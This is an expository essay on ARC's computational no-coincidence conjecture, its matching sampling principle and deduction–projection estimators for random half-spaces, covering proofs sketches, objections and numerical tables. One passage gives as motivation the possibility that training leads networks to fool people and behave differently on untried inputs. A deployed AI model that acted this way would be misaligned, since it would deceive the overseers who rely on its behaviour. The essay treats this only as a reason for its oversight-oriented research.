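For n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in twenty zeros, and we would expect about a million of their outputs to do the same. The probability that none do is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰.

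Real circuits have the property much more often than this. ARC describes a random circuit with n² layers of n gates. Each gate applies one of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits, and the bits are assigned to gates at random. For n = 20, the circuit has 8,000 gates. If all the gates in one layer flip their bits and every other gate does nothing, the circuit flips every bit and has the property. The probability of drawing exactly these gates is 1 in 40,320⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁷⁰⁰⁰, which is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰.

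The conjecture relies on this gap. For n = 20, there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits of this kind. If they all behaved like random rearrangements, the expected number with the property would be less than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ × 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻³⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰. So any circuit with the property presumably has it because of some structure. Jacob Hilton of ARC explains that the property was meant to be too unlikely to occur by chance in any circuit, not only in one drawn at random.

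The calculation assumes that random reversible circuits behave like random rearrangements. Cryptographers conjecture that sufficiently deep ones are pseudorandom, meaning no efficient test can tell them apart from random rearrangements. But no known efficient test detects P(C), so pseudorandomness alone doesn't establish that the property's probability is as low as e^(−2ⁿ).

### Simpler versions that did not work

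ARC first tried the idea on random graphs with three groups of n points, where each pair of points from different groups is connected with probability about 1/√n. The number of triangles averages about n^1.5, with a standard deviation of about n^0.75. ARC treated more than about n^1.75 triangles as an outrageous coincidence. If the number of triangles were normally distributed, this excess of over n standard deviations would be too unlikely to occur in any of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs. The verifier had to run in linear time, because a polynomial-time verifier could just count the triangles.

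This version of the principle is true, but for an uninteresting reason. A typical graph with n = 10,000 has about a million triangles, and each point belongs to about a hundred. If a graph has ten million triangles, some point must belong to at least a thousand of them. In a random graph, almost certainly no point belongs to nearly that many, so the argument can just name this point. The verifier marks the point's neighbours, goes through the list of connections once, and counts those that join two marked neighbours.

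Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with more sides and to permanents. Computing a permanent is #P-hard, so even a quantity that is hard to compute can have surprises that are easy to explain. ARC decided these settings were too simple to be a serious test and turned to circuits.

Its earliest version for circuits used ordinary boolean circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and counted a circuit as surprising if it always output 1. But many natural kinds of random circuit, such as those with very many layers, mostly compute constant functions, so always outputting 1 isn't surprising. And if random circuits did behave like random functions, the verifier could succeed without an argument. About half of each circuit's outputs would be 0, so running it on twenty inputs would turn up a 0 for all but about one in a million circuits.

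ARC then gave the circuits 2n input bits and n output bits, and required that the output never be all zeros. A random function outputs all zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ on each input, so testing a few inputs gives a verifier almost no evidence. This solved the sampling problem, but random circuits of this kind still don't behave like random functions. As far as ARC knows, reversible gates fix that too, because a circuit that maps every input to a different output can't compute a constant function.

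The choice of gates still matters. A commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* pointed out that a circuit made only of Toffoli gates always maps the all-zeros input to itself, so no such circuit has the property P(C). If the conjecture covered only these circuits, a verifier that rejects everything would satisfy it. ARC's choice of gates avoids this problem, but ARC accepts that another loophole might turn up and would revise the conjecture if one did.

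### Why 99% and not 100%?

If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, whatever argument it received, it would be a proof verifier for P(C), and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

Given any boolean circuit C on n bits, we can build a circuit C′ that acts on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. C′ flips every bit of z if C(x) = 0 and changes nothing if C(x) = 1. Because x never changes, applying C′ twice restores the input, so C′ is reversible.

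An input to C′ ends in n zeros when z is all zeros. For such an input, if C(x) = 1, the output also ends in n zeros and the property fails. If C(x) = 0, the last block becomes all ones. So P(C′) holds exactly when C outputs 0 on every input, which means C is unsatisfiable. A footnote in ARC's post mistakenly states that P(C′) holds if and only if C is satisfiable. The corrected version implies the main text's claim that deciding P(C) is coNP-hard.

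For example, let C compute x₁ AND x₂. Then C′ leaves the input with x = 11 and z = 00 unchanged, so C′ lacks the property. If C instead computes x₁ AND (NOT x₁), its output is always 0, so C′ always flips z and the property holds.

A verifier that made no mistakes would therefore give every unsatisfiable circuit a short, quickly checkable certificate, and NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equaled coNP, every circuit with property P would have a short certificate. This is because deciding P(C) is a coNP problem, since a single input that ends in n zeros and whose output also ends in n zeros refutes P(C).

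ARC believes the conjecture even though it also believes that NP and coNP differ. Its reason is that 99% of random objects "look random" but some do not. In a long random string of bits, the share of zeros is almost certainly between 49.9% and 50.1%, but a few strings fall outside that range. A verifier that is allowed some mistakes can accept any circuit whose mix of gates is too unusual. It can also accept every circuit of the form C′, given an argument that the first two blocks never change, without solving the hard problem of whether C is satisfiable.

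The 99% figure has no special significance. An ARC researcher described it in the discussion as a "lazy way" to avoid working out how the error rate should depend on other quantities. He guesses that it could be replaced by all but an exponentially small fraction of circuits, or by 1 − ε for any ε, with arguments or running times that grow as ε shrinks.

### Reducing the verifier's errors

One commenter later found a way to reduce the error rate, given an additional assumption. The construction starts with a verifier V₀ that wrongly accepts at most 1% of the circuits without the property. A wrong acceptance has a short certificate, consisting of an argument that V₀ accepts and an input that shows that the property fails. Deciding whether V₀ wrongly accepts a circuit is therefore an NP problem. Deciding whether a circuit lacks the property is NP-complete, so any NP problem can be translated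 into it in polynomial time. In particular, there is a polynomial-time translation f such that V₀ wrongly accepts C exactly when the circuit f(C) lacks the property.

The improved verifier accepts C only if V₀ accepts both C and f(C), each with a suitable argument. If C has the property, V₀ cannot wrongly accept it, so f(C) also has the property and both checks can succeed. If V₀ wrongly accepts C, then f(C) lacks the property, and V₀ may still reject f(C) in the second check.

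The added assumption is that this second chance works often enough. Whenever a set of wrongly accepted circuits is small enough and recognisable in NP, some translation must place at least a fixed fraction δ of the translated circuits without the property outside that set. After m rounds, the error rate is then at most 0.01 × (1 − δ)ᵐ. The assumption could fail because wrongly accepted circuits are already unusual, and translation might preserve whatever made the verifier accept them.

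Even if the assumption holds, the verifier can be too slow for any computer to run. With δ = ½, it takes 14 rounds to reduce the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million. If each translation squares the size of the circuit, they multiply the exponent of the running time by 2¹⁴ = 16,384, though the running time is still polynomial for any fixed error rate.

Hilton found the strengthened conjecture plausible, and wrote that an unconditional proof that it follows from the original wouldn't much reduce his confidence in the principle. He saw no clear reason to accept the assumption. In any case, the verifier's running time must grow faster than in proportion to log(1/ε), unless NP = coNP. Otherwise, one could set ε below one divided by the number of circuits, and the verifier would make no mistakes while still running in polynomial time. For n = 20, this requires ε of about 10⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰,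 but log(1/ε) is still modest. The commenter who proposed the method is inclined to think the original conjecture is false.

### A version for neural networks

Random reversible circuits are very different from the neural networks that ARC wants to explain. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) look for random networks that could replace these circuits in the conjecture. The networks' outputs on different inputs must be almost independent, and many random networks don't meet this condition.

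Consider two different inputs to a very wide network with random weights, and let k be the correlation between the values that they produce at some layer. Each layer applies a function σ, called the activation function, to these values before the next multiplication by weights. With the weights scaled to keep the size of the values constant, the correlation at the next layer is

c(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / E[σ(z)²],

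where z is a standard Gaussian variable and the numbers a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on describe the shape of σ. The first of them, a₀, is the average of σ(z). If it isn't zero, even two uncorrelated inputs become correlated at the next layer.

This happens with ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A correlation of 0 becomes 1/π, about 0.32, after one layer, then 0.49, then 0.60, and keeps approaching 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives almost the same output for every input of a given size. Subtracting ReLU's average, about 0.40, makes a₀ zero. Each layer then multiplies a small correlation by about 0.73, so it is nearly zero after twenty layers. The function tanh, which is symmetric about zero, has a similar effect.

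Dunbar and Aaronson show that the outputs become nearly independent exactly when σ is nonlinear and averages zero on Gaussian inputs. Their result excludes inputs that are multiples of each other, and it relies on a wide-network approximation with an error of order 1/n for width n. The remaining dependence between outputs is therefore only polynomially small, while for random reversible circuits of polynomial size it is exponentially small. Networks might need exponential width to reach the same level of independence.

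The paper then proposes a no-coincidence conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, each equal to −1 or 1, and n outputs. The supposedly surprising property is that no input makes all the outputs negative, but as printed, this isn't surprising. Each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs makes all n outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number that do so is 1. If the outputs behave independently, the probability that none do is about 1/e, so roughly 37% of random networks would have the property. The verifier would have to accept all of these while accepting at most 1% of random networks, so the conjecture would be false for a reason unrelated to explanations. Using 2n inputs and n outputs would make the expected number 2ⁿ, as in ARC's conjecture, and make the property rare, as intended. The authors say they are "agnostic" about whether their conjecture is true.

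A commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* suggested a property closer to ARC's goal, namely that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicts text from a given source with low average error. But sampling can usually measure an average error with little computation, so a verifier might succeed without an argument, as in ARC's earliest version for circuits.

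### Reasons for doubt

According to the ARC researcher who discussed the 99% figure, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. Some commenters went further and rejected Gowers's principle itself. One pointed to patterns that hold for a very long time before breaking. For every number anyone has checked, for example, a standard formula overestimates how many primes there are up to that number, but mathematicians have proved that it eventually underestimates them. The commenter also pointed to true statements whose shortest proofs, in a given formal system, are astronomically long. With so many patterns and so many unmanageable proofs, it would be strange if every outrageous coincidence had a usable explanation.

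ARC answers that a reason doesn't have to be a proof, and that the verifier doesn't have to read its arguments as proofs. The commenter replied that any system for heuristic arguments would have its own limits, and cited the physicist Stephen Wolfram's view that many computations have no shortcut. For example, if an arbitrary program is still running after 15,000 steps, the only explanation may be that someone ran it and it didn't stop.

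Hilton agrees that many facts have no deeper reason, but he restricts the principle to facts too surprising to be explained by the number of available statements. Ten bits can specify 1,024 statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and none of them needs a deeper reason. The principle applies to an n-bit statement only if its probability is far below 2⁻ⁿ. A large circuit with the property P(C) meets this standard, but an arbitrary program that keeps running does not.

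This also answers a commenter who expected a lucky circuit to turn up given enough chances. The number of circuits of the kind ARC describes grows much more slowly with n than e^(2ⁿ), so the expected number of lucky ones is negligible even when summed over all n ≥ 20. But the calculation again treats each circuit as a random rearrangement, and a sceptic can deny that it applies to circuits, which are not random once someone has written them down. *Extraordinary Types* (2020), a paper on which facts call for explanation, describes a similar philosophical position. According to the paper, supporters of this position hold that only empirical discovery shows which facts have explanations and which are brute, and that thinking about a fact in advance doesn't reveal how likely it is to have an explanation.

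One can also accept Gowers's principle, which is only that a reason exists, and still reject the conjecture. ARC further conjectures that the reason fits into an argument of polynomial length and that a single program can check all such arguments in polynomial time. The estimate of e^(−2ⁿ) suggests that circuits with the property are special in some way, but it doesn't bound the time needed to recognise what makes them special.

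Experiments provide only weak support. When ARC sampled small reversible circuits with the property, their structure made the reason obvious. ARC acknowledges that this leaves the question open for large circuits. Small circuits may also be a poor guide because the counting argument fails for them. For n = 10, a circuit with 100 layers of 10 gates has about 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ possible choices of gates, while the probability of the property is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, so huge numbers of such circuits should have it by chance. The conjecture can still be true, since it concerns what happens as n grows, but its claim is strongest for circuits that are harder to test exhaustively.

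The conjecture may not be proved or refuted for a long time. If NP equaled coNP, it would be true, provided that circuits with the property are as rare as expected. Refuting it would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P and NP differ, which is a major open problem in computer science. One commenter argued that nobody could prove a counterexample, because the proof that its circuits have the property would be the missing argument. ARC replied that this applies only to explicitly constructed counterexamples. A proof could also show that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying the circuit.

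A proof of the conjecture seems equally remote. ARC expects that if the conjecture is true, it is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. ARC still considers it realistic to find a particular verifier that most likely works, even if nobody can ever prove that it does.

### What such a verifier would leave undone

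Even with a working verifier, someone would have to find the arguments. Research on obfuscation, which means rewriting a program to hide how it works without changing what it computes, suggests how hard this could be. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore whether a reversible circuit can be obfuscated through small random changes that each preserve what it computes. Their approach relies on a new assumption, which builds on a conjecture by Gowers, about the pseudorandomness of long random reversible circuits.

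Suppose someone starts with a circuit that obviously has the property P(C) and scrambles it with a polynomial number of such changes. The list of changes is a short argument for the property, since a verifier can undo them one by one and inspect the original. The conjecture would therefore be satisfied, even though a person who sees only the final circuit may have no feasible way to recover the list if the scrambling works as intended.

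The conjecture also sets no limit on the degree of the polynomials, so even a verifier that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps would satisfy it. ARC guesses that arguments of quasi-linear length are enough, which would limit how much the verifier has to read but not how long it takes to check it. An argument that the verifier accepts doesn't have to describe the circuit's structure in any natural way, although ARC hopes to find a verifier for which it does.

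Finally, the verifier only accepts or rejects, while a heuristic estimator returns a number. A circuit that flips every bit certainly has the property, and a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest has it with a probability of about 37%. The verifier accepts both, but an estimator would have to give them different estimates. For most quantities of practical interest, such as how often a circuit outputs 1, the estimator would also have to be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

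## Can a deductive estimate always be had for the price of sampling?

For years the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked that a heuristic estimator be "efficient" without specifying how much computation it could use, so ARC had no benchmark for deciding when a method was good enough. In 2025 it chose as its benchmark the amount of computation needed to reach the same accuracy by random sampling. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a deductive estimator, given a suitable short argument, can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

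### The statement, one quantifier at a time

The principle concerns an architecture M, which is a computation whose parameters θ have not been set, such as a neural network without chosen weights. Setting θ gives a function M_θ that turns a string of n bits into a number. The goal is to estimate the average output of M_θ over all 2ⁿ inputs. Uniformly random bits can also cover more structured inputs, because the first part of M can be a generative model that turns the bits into, say, pictures of animals.

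ARC's first attempt at a statement has these parts:

- For every architecture M, there is an estimator G.
- For every choice of parameters θ, there is an argument π whose length is at most a constant times the length of θ.
- For every tolerance ε > 0, G(θ, π, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), where Time(M_θ) is the time that one run of M_θ takes.
- The squared error of G is at most ε² times the variance of M_θ's output.
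- G is mechanistic, which loosely means that it deduces its estimate from how M_θ is built.

The limits on time and error are those of sampling with 1/ε² runs.

The estimator is chosen before the parameters, so nobody can tailor it to a particular network. The argument is chosen after the parameters, so it can describe any network, however awkward. But the argument is chosen before the tolerance, so the same argument has to work for both a quick, rough estimate and a slow, precise one.

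ARC limits the argument's length for two reasons. It wants to eventually build up the argument while a network is training, so updating the argument should take no more computation than updating the network. It also thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have non-redundant structure much larger than the object itself.

### An argument that states the answer

This version doesn't rule out the trivial estimator from the second section, which returns whatever number its argument contains.

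ARC's remedy is to ask many questions about the same parameters. The function now takes two inputs, a context c and a string x, and the estimator has to estimate the average of M_θ(c, x) over x for a randomly chosen c. The argument can depend on θ but not on c. The condition on the error becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

where E_c and E_x are averages over contexts and over strings x, and Var_x is the variance over x for a fixed context. The other conditions stay the same.

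The repair blocks the trick only for architectures with long contexts. A context of 100 bits has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible values, each with its own average, and no argument of the permitted length could list all those averages. But a context of 10 bits has only 1,024 values, and their averages would easily fit into the argument for a network with a million parameters.

The error is averaged over contexts because requiring accuracy on every context would be too strict. Suppose M treats c as a program and runs it on x. An estimator that was accurate for every c would have to handle the most difficult programs with an argument that can't depend on c.

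The context can also express average-case problems. If a network's weights are random, they can all go into c, which leaves θ empty. The estimator then needs no argument because, as *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains, a random network has no structure that needs pointing out. The instances that ARC has solved so far, which the next two sections describe, are average-case problems.

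### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and explains the term mainly through examples. In one, a simple heuristic argument suggests that a function's average output over its 2ⁿ inputs is 0, and nothing else is known about the function. The estimator then runs the function on a hundred inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because the hundred outputs give no structural reason to change the estimate of 0 for the other inputs. For n = 20, that is about 0.0001.

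If the function always returns 1, the mechanistic estimate is almost as wrong as it could be. ARC believes that a short argument would then explain why the output is always 1, but the estimator may not give an estimate of 1 until it receives that argument.

A later essay from ARC, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives a general rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles behaviour one has seen. The rule also applies inside a network. If two neurons are correlated on a hundred inputs, a mechanistic estimator may not infer from this that they are correlated in general. The same restriction applies to any other object derived from the network, however complicated.

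The essay's main example is the Liouville function λ, which equals +1 for whole numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for those with an odd number, counting repeated factors. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 gives +1, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 gives −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion).

Sampling evaluates λ at m random numbers, adds up the results and divides by m. The mechanistic estimator starts with an expected value of 0 for every number, on the assumption that λ is +1 about half the time and that its value at one number doesn't help predict its value at another. It then replaces the 0 with the true value wherever it evaluates λ. After m evaluations, it returns the same sum as sampling, but divided by 2³⁰ instead of m.

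Suppose that m = 1,000 and the values add up to 40. Sampling gives 0.04, and the mechanistic estimate is about 0.00000004. If λ behaves like a series of fair coin flips, the true average is typically about 1/√(2³⁰) = 1/32,768 in size, or 0.00003, so the mechanistic estimate is about a thousand times closer than the sampling estimate. If λ doesn't behave like this, the mechanistic estimate could be very inaccurate. Mathematicians can prove that λ averages out to zero in the long run, but not that its values are independent. ARC's position is that if they aren't independent, there is an argument the estimator could use to account for how they are related.

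A mechanistic estimator may choose its m numbers at random. Mechanistic estimation and sampling can then evaluate λ at the same numbers and differ only in what they divide by. ARC's earlier rule of thumb, that a deductive algorithm avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, is therefore only approximate.

ARC also allows one exception to the general rule, which is that an estimator can learn facts about the outside world from samples when it has no way to deduce them, such as how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice. ARC accepts this because training optimises a network to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the outside world in that way. For example, if the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with an unknown mean, the estimator can infer the mean from samples and then deduce how the network behaves on the resulting distribution.

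### Meeting the other conditions without any understanding

The lack of a definition matters because the limits on time and error are easy to meet without understanding the function. Sampling has a mean squared error of σ²/N as long as the N inputs are pairwise independent. Two random n-bit strings, a and b, are enough to generate up to 2ⁿ such inputs, by computing a × i + b in a finite field for different values of i. Since the squared error averages σ²/N over all choices of a and b, at least one choice has a squared error no larger than that, and an argument can consist of just that choice.

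The same reasoning works when the error is also averaged over contexts. One pair of strings for each power of two up to 2ⁿ covers every tolerance, up to a constant factor in the running time. The pairs take up about 2n² bits in total, which is within the limit for a network with n² or more weights. For large networks, deterministic pseudorandom sampling can therefore match the accuracy of ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation, if generating each input takes no longer than running the network on it.

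Only the requirement to be mechanistic excludes this estimator, which divides by N and so treats the inputs it has checked as representative. "Mechanistic" has no definition yet, though ARC says its opinions about what counts are strong enough to guide research. Until the term is defined, nobody can prove or refute the principle in full. ARC can still establish particular cases, because a specific algorithm can be clearly mechanistic without a definition.

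### The case for the principle

ARC's argument for the principle starts from the 100-bit circuit in the first section, whose average output is about 0.49 rather than the predicted 0.5. If its outputs were 2¹⁰⁰ independent coin flips, their average would typically differ from 0.5 by only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the gap is far too large to be chance. ARC infers that some structure in the circuit explains the gap, and describes two forms this structure could take.

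Different gates may reuse the same inputs, as in the circuit with three random bits. It is then enough to point out the correlations in an argument, without running the circuit.

The other possibility is that only the first ten bits affect the output, which leaves 1,024 distinct cases. If each case's output is a coin flip, the share that output 1 typically differs from half by about 0.016, so a share of 49% is ordinary chance variation. The argument should include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but not the 49% share, because nothing explains that number. The estimator has to find the share by running the circuit on all 1,024 cases, which takes about a tenth of the 10,000 runs that sampling needs to detect the gap.

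If the budget is too small for this, the estimator can run as many cases as possible and count each of the others as ½. After m runs, its expected squared error is (1,024 − m)/(4 × 1,024²), averaged over circuits whose 1,024 outputs are coin flips. The expected squared error of sampling is 1/(4m).

| Runs | Squared error, deduction | Squared error, sampling | Sampling's error divided by deduction's |
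|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.00024 | 0.016 | 65 |
| 128 | 0.00021 | 0.0020 | 9 |
| 512 | 0.00012 | 0.00049 | 4 |
| 960 | 0.000015 | 0.00026 | 17 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 0.00024 | – |

The advantage is smallest at 512 runs, where the estimator has checked half the cases. ARC expects many functions to have a similar range of budgets, in which much of the work is checking cases that have no explanation and deduction helps only a little. This is why the goal of the general principle is only to match sampling.

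ARC hopes to do much better than sampling on functions with a lot of structure. Suppose a function outputs 1 only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and an argument shows that the conditions are independent. The probability that all three hold is 10⁻¹⁸. Detecting such an event by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million runs are enough to roughly estimate the probability of each condition, and these estimates can then be multiplied.

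ARC expects that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every function would far outperform it on trained networks, because these networks have so much structure. The principle doesn't guarantee this, since an estimator exactly as accurate as sampling on every network would also satisfy it.

For rare events, matching the accuracy of sampling can be trivial. If an output has a probability of one in a million, an estimator that always returns 0 has a squared error of 10⁻¹², while sampling with a thousand runs has an expected squared error of about 10⁻⁹. Wu and colleagues observe that sampling with N runs is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1/N.

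### How much depends on explanations existing?

Gowers's principle implies that the gap of 0.01 must have an explanation, but the argument also requires two things that the principle doesn't provide. First, the explanation has to fit into a string about as long as θ. ARC's philosophical reason for expecting this is that the alternative would be an outrageous coincidence, which relies on Gowers's principle again. Second, the estimator has to turn the explanation into an accurate number using no more computation than sampling, and ARC supports this only with examples and intuition. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is weaker, since it requires only that the length and time be polynomial.

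One part of the case, shown in the table, follows from arithmetic alone and doesn't depend on the belief. If the argument accounts for all the structure and what remains behaves like independent coin flips, then checking some cases and counting each of the others as ½ gives a more accurate estimate than sampling.

However, a failed estimate doesn't count against the belief. ARC reasons that if an estimator still does worse than sampling when given an argument, the argument must have left out part of the structure. This won't convince someone who doubts that a complete argument exists. A long series of failures would be stronger evidence. In the later essay, ARC admits that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem where someone has to identify structure and give it to an estimator, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

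Selection is the only explanation for some deviations. Suppose each θ gives a completely different random function, and someone picks the θ whose average output is furthest from ½. If θ has a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 functions to choose from, and the most extreme average is nearly 1,200 standard deviations from ½. Hilton excludes such lucky facts from Gowers's principle, but the matching sampling principle covers every θ, including the one picked here.

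ARC answers that the argument may simply be a claim that θ is unusually unlucky, which the estimator may use without checking, since the principle doesn't require a check. Requiring checkable arguments would mean allowing the estimator more computation, and ARC suggests |θ| times as much, where |θ| is the length of θ. In the example, an estimate of ½ remains as accurate as sampling until the number of samples reaches roughly 2ⁿ/|θ|. By that point, the estimator is allowed enough computation to run the function on all 2ⁿ inputs. For a network with a million parameters, however, the estimator could take a million times as long as sampling, and ARC doesn't expect that to be feasible.

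"Mechanistic" is harder to define if the estimator can accept its argument's claims without proof. An argument could include the claim that a particular thousand inputs happen to be representative. An estimator that averaged over those inputs would then be relying on its argument, not on its own assumption about unseen inputs. ARC would probably reject such an argument, because it thinks arguments should not include accidental facts about θ unless the process that selected θ caused them. But this condition is also informal and would need a definition.

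### One estimator for every program

ARC also states the principle without a tolerance, by setting ε to 1. The estimator then has about as long as one run of M takes, and must be at least as accurate as the output of a single random run. The number of samples is instead built into the architecture, through a function M′ that takes m inputs, runs M on each and returns the average. One run of M′ takes m times as long as one run of M, and its output has 1/m of the variance, so matching one run of M′ is the same as matching m runs of M. For m = 10,000, this is the original condition with ε = 0.01. The two versions aren't quite equivalent, because the one without ε allows a different estimator for each m, while the original requires a single estimator for all tolerances.

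Another version of the principle covers all computer programs at once. A universal Turing machine U is a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program from its code. Let θ be the code of a program, and let U_θ(c, x) be its output on c and x, with a forced stop after a million steps. If the principle holds for U, a single estimator works for every program, given a suitable argument for each, and it runs in time O(1/ε²) because the million-step limit is a constant.

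This special case would imply the full principle. Any architecture M can be written as a program, and adding the parameters θ gives a program θ′ that is only a constant longer than θ, where the constant depends on M. An estimator for M can therefore translate M_θ into U_θ′ and run the universal estimator on it, together with the argument for θ′. The limit would have to be higher for computations of more than a million steps.

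ARC sketches a possible way to build the universal estimator. Call a program efficiently compressible if a much shorter program can reconstruct it in time proportional to its length. Suppose we had an estimator that needed no arguments but worked only for programs that aren't efficiently compressible. For any other program, the argument could be a compressed version that can't be compressed further. The estimator would check that this version reconstructs the original and then estimate the compressed version's average output. The plan assumes that any structure that could make the estimate wrong also makes the program compressible. ARC also hopes that a method that works for random programs will work for every program that can't be compressed.

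The principle also applies to random programs without arguments, where c is the program's code and θ is empty. The error averaged over programs has to shrink along with ε, and every program has some chance of being drawn, so the estimates must eventually converge to the right answer for every program. ARC calls this claim "arguably bold" and expects that such an estimator would have to search systematically for structure.

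The convergence could be extremely slow. Suppose all outputs are 0 or 1 and one program has probability 2⁻⁵⁰. The bound on the average error then allows an error of up to 2²⁴ε for this program, so it guarantees nothing about the program until 1/ε² exceeds 2⁴⁸, which is about 280 trillion runs.

### Can deduction match every other method?

One reader of ARC's proposal objected that simple Monte Carlo sampling is a weak baseline. Better sampling methods exist, such as importance sampling, which draws more inputs from the regions that matter most and reweights the results to compensate. ARC replied that these methods do better by exploiting structure in the function, and that a mechanistic estimator can exploit the same structure.

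ARC added that its principle almost implies this. Any sophisticated sampling method whose estimates are right on average can be treated as a function of its random bits. The function's average output is the quantity we want, and its variance is the method's mean squared error. The version of the principle with ε = 1 then provides a mechanistic estimator that is at least as accurate in about the same time. The implication is incomplete because this version allows a different estimator for each sampling method.

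The reader answered that the benefit comes from using structure, whether or not one also samples. This is a fair criticism of how ARC presents its results, because a mechanistic estimator that beats simple Monte Carlo sampling might not beat a sampling method that uses the same structure. To justify avoiding sampling altogether, ARC has to rely on its other reason, that a network might behave differently on inputs nobody has tried.

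Another reader asked whether the existing theory of very wide networks covered the problem. An ARC researcher replied that this theory mostly describes how a network's output on given inputs varies over random choices of weights. In ARC's problem, the weights are fixed and the inputs vary.

Wu and colleagues conjecture more broadly that a mechanistic method can match or exceed any estimation procedure if it has access to the training history or selection process behind any parameters involved. Their intuition is that checking things blindly should never be better than choosing deliberately what to check.

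Wu and colleagues illustrate the conjecture with two neural networks that play chess. The usual way to estimate how often one beats the other is to have them play. If there are no draws, 10,000 independent games give the win rate to within about half a percentage point. According to the conjecture, the same amount of computation would be enough to deduce the win rate just as accurately from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of the networks' strategies, without playing any games. They call the conjecture bold and suggest investigating it on simpler problems, such as matrix permanents, boolean circuits and cellular automata.

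## How do the algorithms for random constraints and random matrices keep to the price of sampling?

ARC first matched sampling on a problem from high-dimensional geometry. Given k random unit vectors v₁, …, v_k in n dimensions, the problem is to estimate the probability p that another random unit vector x has a nonnegative dot product with all of them. Each vector v defines a half-space, the set of points x with v·x ≥ 0, so p is the share of the sphere that lies in all k half-spaces. Equivalently, p is how often a single layer of k ReLU neurons with random weights outputs only zeros.

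Sampling draws 1/ε² vectors x and computes k dot products for each, with n multiplications per dot product, so it takes O(kn/ε²) time. In the Alignment Research Center's version of the problem, a deductive estimator has to achieve a lower squared error than sampling, averaged over the random choice of v₁, …, v_k, in about the same time. As with random networks, the estimator needs no argument.

### Two half-spaces

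A single half-space always contains half of the sphere. For two half-spaces, the presumption of independence gives ½ × ½ = ¼, but the true probability depends on the dot product ρ = v₁·v₂:

p = ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

In 100 dimensions, ρ is typically about 0.1 in size, so p typically differs from ¼ by about 0.016. The average of 10,000 samples is typically off by 0.004, so an estimator that always returned ¼ would be less accurate than sampling. For two half-spaces we can use the exact formula, but nobody knows a comparably simple one for four or more.

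### Multiplying in one half-space at a time

Let h_t(x) be 1 if v_t·x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. Then p is the average of the product h₁(x)h₂(x)…h_k(x). ARC's algorithm builds up a polynomial that approximates this product:

1. Start with the constant polynomial 1.
2. Multiply it by h₁. The result is no longer a polynomial, so replace it with the polynomial of degree at most d that is closest to it in mean squared error over random x.
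3. Do the same with h₂, and so on up to h_k.
4. Return the exact average of the final polynomial.

ARC calls this kind of method a deduction–projection estimator. The deduction step carries out one piece of the computation, and the projection step simplifies the result so that its description doesn't keep growing. The degree d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². If n = 100 and ε² = 1/10,000, then d = 2, since 100² = 10,000.

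The calculation is easiest if x is a Gaussian vector instead of a unit vector. This doesn't change p, because the length of x has no effect on the sign of a dot product. Write φ for 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The best approximation to h₁ of degree 2 or less is

½ + φ(v₁·x),

which has no quadratic part. It is a poor approximation to a function that is always 0 or 1. It exceeds 1 when v₁·x is above 1.25, and it is negative when v₁·x is below −1.25. But if we multiply it by h₂ and take the average, we get

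¼ + φ²ρ = ¼ + ρ/(2π).

This is the exact formula with ρ in place of arcsin(ρ). For ρ = 0.1, the estimate is 0.26592 and the true value is 0.26594. The errors below are averaged over random pairs of vectors in 100 dimensions.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always return ¼ | 0.00025 |
| 10,000 samples | 0.000019 |
| Polynomial of degree 2 | 0.00000001 |

### Where the cost arises

A polynomial of degree 2 in 100 variables has 5,151 coefficients: one constant, 100 linear and 5,050 quadratic. Finding the best polynomial is a linear regression problem, and when the polynomial is written in the usual form, the best value of one coefficient can depend on the others. For example, x₁² has an average of 1, so changing its coefficient also changes the best value of the constant. The direct method multiplies a vector by a table that has a row and a column for every coefficient. This table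 has about 26.5 million entries, and the algorithm uses it for each half-space. Sampling takes only 10,000 × 100 = 1 million multiplications per half-space. In general there can be about 1/ε² coefficients, so the number of multiplications in the direct method grows as 1/ε⁴.

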